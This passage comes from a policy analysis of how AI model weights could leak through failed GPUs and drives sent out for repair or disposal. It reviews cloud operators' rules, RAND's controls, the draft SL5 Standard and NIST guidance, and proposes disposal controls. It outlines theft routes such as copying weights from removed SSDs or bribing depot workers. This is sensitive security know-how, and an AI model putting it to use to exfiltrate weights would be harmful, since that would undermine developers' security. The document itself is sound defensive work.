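Microsoft's rule covers the hardware on its list of data-bearing devices, which includes hard disks, SSDs, USB drives, memory cards, modules that combine DRAM with non-volatile storage, and HSM cards, which store cryptographic keys. The list doesn't include GPUs or ordinary DRAM modules. It does include "IO Accelerator cards", but these are probably flash storage cards, not AI accelerators. AWS's rule covers "media storage devices", and Google's describes hard drives. As of October 2026, a search found no statement by any cloud operator that it destroys GPUs or ordinary memory modules.

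Cost is one likely reason. The table compares a failed GPU with a dead local SSD, both under warranty, at a site with 100,000 GPUs. The GPU price, about $52,000 for a B200, is the Chinese price given earlier and is probably too high. The SSD price of $2,000 is also the one assumed earlier. The table uses 1,000 failed GPUs a year, a round number within the earlier estimate of several hundred to several thousand.

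| | Dead SSD | Failed GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the free replacement | $2,000 | $52,000 |
| Number a year | 115 | 1,000 |
| Yearly cost of forfeiting every replacement | $230,000 | $52 million |
| Weights it may hold after an hour without power | Up to seven copies of a 1 TB model | Almost certainly none |

Destroying the GPUs would cost over 200 times as much as destroying the SSDs and do much less to protect the weights. A contract that lets the operator keep failed GPUs could reduce the cost, but the vendor would probably charge more for it than for a similar contract for drives, because the vendor would lose parts it could have repaired and sent to other customers. Destroying broken GPUs would still cost the operator money after the warranty ends, because the repair trade in Shenzhen gives them a resale value.

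There is even less reason to destroy ordinary memory modules. Even the NSA accepts an hour without power as sufficient, and the modules can then be reused or sold.

The NSA doesn't mention HBM by name, but the same hour should be enough for it. For the small flash chips on a GPU board, the manual's rule for printers suggests removing the non-volatile memory, destroying it separately and treating the rest of the machine by its own rules. A technician would have to unsolder the chips, and the board wouldn't work again until someone fitted replacements with the right firmware. The vendor might also refuse the altered board under warranty.

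An operator that wants to destroy a whole GPU could look for a disintegrator approved for circuit boards, which are among the items the NSA tests these machines on. Staff would probably have to remove the heatsink first. Destroying the whole GPU might be worth $52,000 if nobody can identify all the memory chips on the board, or if one of them holds a key that the operator can't replace.

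## What AI security frameworks require of hardware that leaves

NIST's sanitization guidelines have no category for model weights, and the cloud companies' published rules for destroying hardware mention drives but not GPUs. Security frameworks written for AI developers could fill these gaps, but the main public ones go into more detail on people, networks and incoming hardware than on parts that leave for repair or disposal.

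### How RAND chose and scored attacks

RAND's 2024 report, which defines the attacker categories OC1 to OC5, also lists 38 ways to steal weights and describes five security levels. Each level is meant to withstand the attackers in the matching category, so Security Level 5 (SL5) is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the leading state services.

RAND put an attack on the list if it met one of three tests: someone had carried it out against a real digital system, most experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or several experts testified to secret cases. The first test doesn't require the attack to have involved weights, so the 2009 theft of unencrypted drives from BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee would meet it.

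RAND scored how feasible each attack is for each category by collecting estimates from its experts, showing them draft scores and holding workshops where they could debate. The published scores are rough averages. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, so the score for a particular physical attack may be based on few opinions. Opinions on physical access also varied widely. The scores are better for ranking attacks than for estimating the chance that one succeeds.

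RAND recommends interfaces that let programs use the weights without being able to copy them. These interfaces restrict software on a running system, but they don't protect a drive removed from it.

RAND also sees no point in securing particular copies of a model once its developer has published the weights. A drive that has held only open-weight models therefore needs no special disposal to protect them, though it may still contain keys or customer data.

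### RAND's control for decommissioned hardware

A later guide, RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, addresses disposal directly. In control COP.PIS-3, it tells organizations with their own computing facilities to "enforce secure storage, chain-of-custody tracking, and destruction for decommissioned hardware". Its stated reason is that someone might recover sensitive data or model weights from discarded or relocated equipment.

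Morgan Stanley would have kept its drives off the auction site if it had followed this control. But the word "decommissioned" leaves out some of the hardware at risk. A GPU that fails under warranty goes back to the vendor as part of normal operation, and staff might not think of it as decommissioned. A developer that adopts the control should extend it to parts removed for repair or replacement.

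The control's requirement of "destruction" is also too broad. Taken literally, it covers even memory modules, which lose their data within minutes of losing power. It is too vague for SSDs, because it doesn't specify whether the pieces must be small enough that every flash chip is broken.

COP.PIS-3 appears in a table for on-premises computing. The corresponding table for cloud computing covers access, monitoring, network security and hardened systems, but not hardware disposal. RAND may have assumed that the cloud company handles disposal. A developer that rents servers could still require the three duties in COP.PIS-3 by contract.

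A neighboring control calls for video surveillance and entry logs, kept for 90 days. Ninety days is too short for investigating lost hardware. Morgan Stanley heard from the buyer in Oklahoma nearly a year after its project had ended, and by then a 90-day log would no longer have shown who removed the drives. An operator should keep removal and exit records for as long as the weights on the hardware remain sensitive.

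### The SL5 Standard and its missing families

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is turning RAND's highest security level into a detailed standard. The first version, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is a preliminary draft. It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who spend years on an operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. Such an attacker could easily afford to bribe a depot worker or set up a front company to buy scrap.

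The standard is an *overlay* on NIST's SP 800-53. It takes controls from that catalog and adds guidance or fills in values that NIST leaves to each organization. Version 0.1 has 43 controls from 10 of the catalog's 20 families. It leaves out the maintenance family, which contains the repair controls MA-2 and MA-5, and the media protection family, which contains the sanitization control MP-6.

It does include nine supply chain controls, but not SR-12, the control on component disposal. SR-12 requires an organization to specify which data, documents, tools and components it will dispose of and how, and then to do so. NIST notes that disposal can happen at any point in a system's life, and gives complete routers and servers as examples of equipment that may still contain sensitive information. SR-11(2), which is also absent, requires the organization to keep control of the configuration of parts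 waiting for repair and repaired parts waiting to go back into service.

Thiergart and colleagues explain that the first version covers only measures that organizations must plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. They write that SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, and they plan to base the complete version on Impact Level 6 (IL6), the US Department of Defense's standard for cloud providers that handle secret information. IL6 incorporates the strictest FedRAMP baseline, so the complete version should include the controls on maintenance, sanitization and disposal.

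This explanation is plausible, because a company can write a procedure for dead drives in weeks but can't build a shielded data center that quickly. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so, which is ample time to put a disposal procedure in place. But when the stricter rules take effect, the developer can't recall hardware that has already left.

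The disposal controls may also apply indirectly. Thiergart and colleagues refer readers to another NIST publication, SP 800-161, for hardware supply chains. Its controls include SR-11(2) and SR-12, according to myctrl.tools' *SR — Supply Chain Risk Management*. However, the SL5 Standard cites SP 800-161 for specific tasks, such as testing components and assessing suppliers, and a company could do all of them without reading the pages on disposal.

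The task force updated its online edition on June 4, 2026, but the update probably added no rules on repair or disposal. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) still gives the version as 0.1, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), the edition's front page, still lists 43 controls in 10 families.

The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online tool for choosing controls, also starts from IL6. It offers optional additions for organizations that make further security assumptions, such as that construction firms can't be trusted. An addition for organizations that distrust repair depots would fit the same format.

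### Hardware in the Red Zone

Several of the standard's rules still affect outgoing hardware. The most basic one limits where protected information, including weights and keys, can be processed and stored. The task force's architecture confines it to *Red Zones*, which are hardened areas built to the US government's specifications for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. A vendor's depot isn't a Red Zone, so on a strict reading a drive with readable weights can't go there, even under a confidentiality contract. The standard doesn't state this consequence or specify where to hold failed drives.

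The rules for alarms require guards to respond within 5 minutes if sensitive material is in the open, and within 15 minutes if staff have locked it in an approved container. A cart of failed drives would count as open storage. But a thief with the right equipment could copy a 1 TB model from a fast SSD in less than 3 minutes, or pocket the drive in seconds. Locking up each drive as soon as it leaves its server is therefore safer than relying on guards.

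Only staff with the highest of five internal clearances may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. A cleared person has to accompany vendors continuously and log what they do. This is close to MA-5, but stricter because it requires a second authorized person.

The second person makes theft much harder. If each employee has a 2% chance of being dishonest, which is Nevo's illustrative figure, the chance that both members of a pair are dishonest is 0.04% (0.02²). If 50 employees always work in the same 25 pairs, the chance that every pair includes at least one honest person is about 99% (0.9996²⁵), compared with a 36% chance that all 50 are honest.

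NIST suggests rotating the people who share such duties, to make collusion harder. Rotation gives potential partners less time to build trust, but any two dishonest employees may then eventually work together. The chance that a group of 50 includes at least two dishonest employees is about 26%. They would still have to find each other, so rotation may be worthwhile, but the 99% figure no longer applies.

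The rule requires little staff time. If a site with 100,000 GPUs replaces 1,000 a year, and each replacement takes two hours with two cleared employees present, the work adds up to 4,000 hours a year, or about two full-time jobs. Vetting those employees is likely to be harder. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough against this kind of attacker without government help.

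The standard requires pairs of interlocking doors at the exits to stop one person from following another through. The guidance for these doors doesn't cover what people carry, so an authorized person could walk out with an SSD. Google's metal detectors address that problem.

### Limits on outgoing data

Computers with direct access to the weights sit in *Weight Enclaves*, isolated networks inside the Red Zone. Thiergart and colleagues require hardware that limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that copying a model over the network would take impractically long even if nobody noticed. Each organization chooses its own limit. At about 32 KB per second, for example, copying 1 TB would take a year.

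A 7.68 TB SSD fits in a bag and holds more data than that connection could send in seven years. A more effective limit makes the drives more attractive to a thief, so an operator that installs one should tighten its control over removed hardware at the same time.

The limit also creates more hardware to protect, because any transfer too large for the connection has to travel on encrypted physical media "with appropriate physical safeguards", which the standard doesn't specify. Thiergart and colleagues give the speculative example of training a model at several sites that exchange updates on physical media every day. For a model with one trillion parameters, an update at two bytes per parameter would be 2 TB, which fits on one drive. If two sites each sent one drive a day, they would make 730 shipments a year. If one shipment in 10,000 went missing, the chance of losing at least one in a year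 would be about 7%.

Such a loss is tolerable only if the key travels separately from the drive. The sending site can then delete the key after each delivery.

IL6 would add rules for transporting media. According to myctrl.tools, the control MP-5 requires a provider to define how it protects media in transit and to have an authorizing official approve the measures. The drives still need disposal when they wear out, and more urgently than most, because each has carried model data.

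### Keys inside accelerators

The standard's most important requirement for disposal concerns chips, though Thiergart and colleagues don't present it as a disposal measure. Data must arrive at an AI accelerator encrypted. The accelerator decrypts it internally and encrypts it again before the host computer can read it. If this works as intended, the local SSDs and host memory never contain readable weights. A failed SSD, otherwise the most dangerous part of a server, would hold only encrypted data and would never have held the key.

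The key would be in the accelerator instead. The standard requires each accelerator in a Weight Enclave to have a protected store, inaccessible to the host, for the keys that decrypt incoming data. A GPU that fails today is fairly harmless because its HBM loses the weights within minutes. A GPU built to this standard might go to a depot with a key that decrypts the weights on a drive, if its store keeps such keys without power. The standard doesn't specify whether it should. The operator would have to make sure that the GPU's keys were gone, or that nobody could get the data they decrypt.

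Tamper protection could help, and Thiergart and colleagues require it wherever confidential data are unencrypted, including in the processor and its memory. They suggest that the response to tampering may include erasing sensitive data, but erasure is optional, and an accelerator without a battery can't respond if someone opens it while the power is off. Where hardware does erase data, an honest repair technician might trigger the erasure too, so the vendor and the owner should agree in advance on how to service it.

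The standard also gives each accelerator a permanent identity key, like the one in recent NVIDIA GPUs, which lets other computers check the accelerator and its firmware before sending it weights. If the maker burns this key into the chip, the owner can't change it and has to remove a departing GPU from the key server's list instead.

Current products fall short of these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues report that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on the host's processor for memory isolation and code verification, and that makers of commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks from the threats they defend against. An operator therefore shouldn't count on confidential computing to protect a GPU in someone else's possession.

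### Parts that come back

The standard is stronger on hardware that enters the site. It calls for physical inspection of critical components before first use and periodically afterward, with techniques such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. NIST's text for this control, SR-10, applies to components that have been outside the organization's control, so it covers a board that returns from a repair depot.

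Someone at the repair depot may have altered the board. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious code in a motherboard's firmware can survive a new drive and a reinstalled operating system. Inspecting every repaired board thoroughly would probably cost more than many of them are worth. A developer worried about state attackers could instead refuse to take back any part that has left its facility, and install only new replacements that it has inspected.

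A related control, SR-9(1), extends protection against tampering over a component's whole life, including maintenance and disposal. Thiergart and colleagues add guidance that names design, manufacturing and integration, the stages at which an attacker could put a backdoor into a chip.

### NIST's work on AI data centers

Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, is an early step toward US government guidelines for AI data centers. It covers only the computing environment, and a related project will cover the building, the supply chain and the staff. Returning hardware for repair involves all three, which may explain why it isn't among the draft's fourteen threat headings.

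The draft treats failed hardware mainly as a threat to continuity. Guo and Tomlinson recommend spare capacity, monitoring and frequent checkpoints so that a training run can continue when a GPU or disk fails, and they note that the storage system can hide a disk failure from the programs that use it. Someone still has to remove the failed disk, but the draft doesn't cover its removal or what happens to it afterwards.

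The draft uses the term "chain of custody" for data. Guo and Tomlinson want operators to record what happens to training data from collection until it influences a model's weights. An operator that builds such a system could extend it to the drives that store the weights.

The frameworks' one passage on leftover data is about GPU memory that isn't cleared between customers. Clearing it would also reduce the risk of leaks during repairs, because a GPU that fails while idle would then hold no weights.

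Guo and Tomlinson conclude that AI data centers lack established security standards of their own. They plan to develop guidelines from NIST's work on supercomputers, including the overlay SP 800-234, which NIST completed in May 2026. That overlay builds on the moderate baseline of SP 800-53, as do the overlays NIST is preparing for AI software. NIST (2026) assumes in an outline for one of the AI overlays that an organization has already implemented the moderate baseline, and asks readers whether this assumption is sound.

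SR-11(2) and SR-12 are in even the low baseline, which is meant for systems where a breach would do limited harm. *SR*, an online list of that baseline's supply chain controls, includes both. A federal agency must therefore already have chosen disposal methods. A private AI developer may never have adopted any baseline, in which case an overlay that assumes one would add detailed rules for AI to a program with no rules for old drives.

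### What developers make public

Thiergart and colleagues thank the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, among others, but note that the people they thank don't necessarily endorse everything in the document. Helping to draft a voluntary standard also doesn't commit a company to follow it, so the acknowledgments are not evidence of how either company handles a failed drive.

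Published safety policies are an uncertain guide too. RAND accepts that developers can't responsibly reveal everything about their security, so a company whose policy doesn't mention repairs may still have strict internal rules for them. RAND also argues that outsiders need a common understanding of how a company's measures translate into actual security.

Disposal rules are good candidates for publication because they would be of little use to a thief. An attacker would gain almost nothing, for example, from learning that every drive is destroyed in a disintegrator on site. The large cloud companies already publish their rules in outline. A developer could state whether drives that held weights ever leave its sites intact, what it does with drives that no longer respond, and whether the companies that rent it servers must follow the same rules.

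An outside check would make such a statement more convincing. Under the SL5 Standard, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager can approve its facilities. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government approval.

### Existing baselines or rules for accelerators

Both the SL5 task force and NIST rely on existing baselines for ordinary security measures. This seems right for drives, because MA-2, MP-6 and SR-12 already cover repair, sanitization and disposal. Morgan Stanley's failures came from ignoring ordinary precautions rather than from a lack of rules. Separate disposal rules for AI would give auditors and contractors another document to reconcile.

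Like MA-2 and MP-6, SR-12 lets each organization decide what it covers, so a company could comply by listing only laptops and paper files. An overlay can fix this by filling in the control's blanks, as the SL5 Standard does for other controls. The entries below are examples, not quotations from any framework.

| Control | What the organization must specify | Possible entry for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
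| SR-12 | Components to dispose of | Drives, GPU boards, motherboards and network cards from any server that handled weights or their keys |
| SR-12 | Methods | Drives: destruction on site. GPU boards: identity rejected, other keys replaced, an hour without power |
| SR-11(2) | Components awaiting repair | The same parts, listed by serial number and locked up |
| SR-10 | Components to inspect | Every part that has been at a depot |

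These four entries would cover most of what is special about AI hardware today. They require no new technology, and a developer could adopt them without waiting for any standard to change.

The case for separate rules is stronger for future accelerators, because no procedure can make up for a function the chip lacks. Owners would benefit from a command that erases all of an accelerator's memory and keys and then proves that it has done so, as L.O.C.K. does for drives. They also need a way to make the keys useless when the accelerator no longer works, and a complete statement of volatility for the board.

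Thiergart and colleagues say that buyers must request security features before the maker finalizes a chip's design, and their standard already lists features for purchasing contracts, such as memory isolation and tamper protection. Buyers must request erasure at the end of an accelerator's life just as early, so by the task force's criterion it belongs in the first version. Space for a disintegrator inside the Red Zone also belongs there, since it is much easier to plan before construction than to add later.
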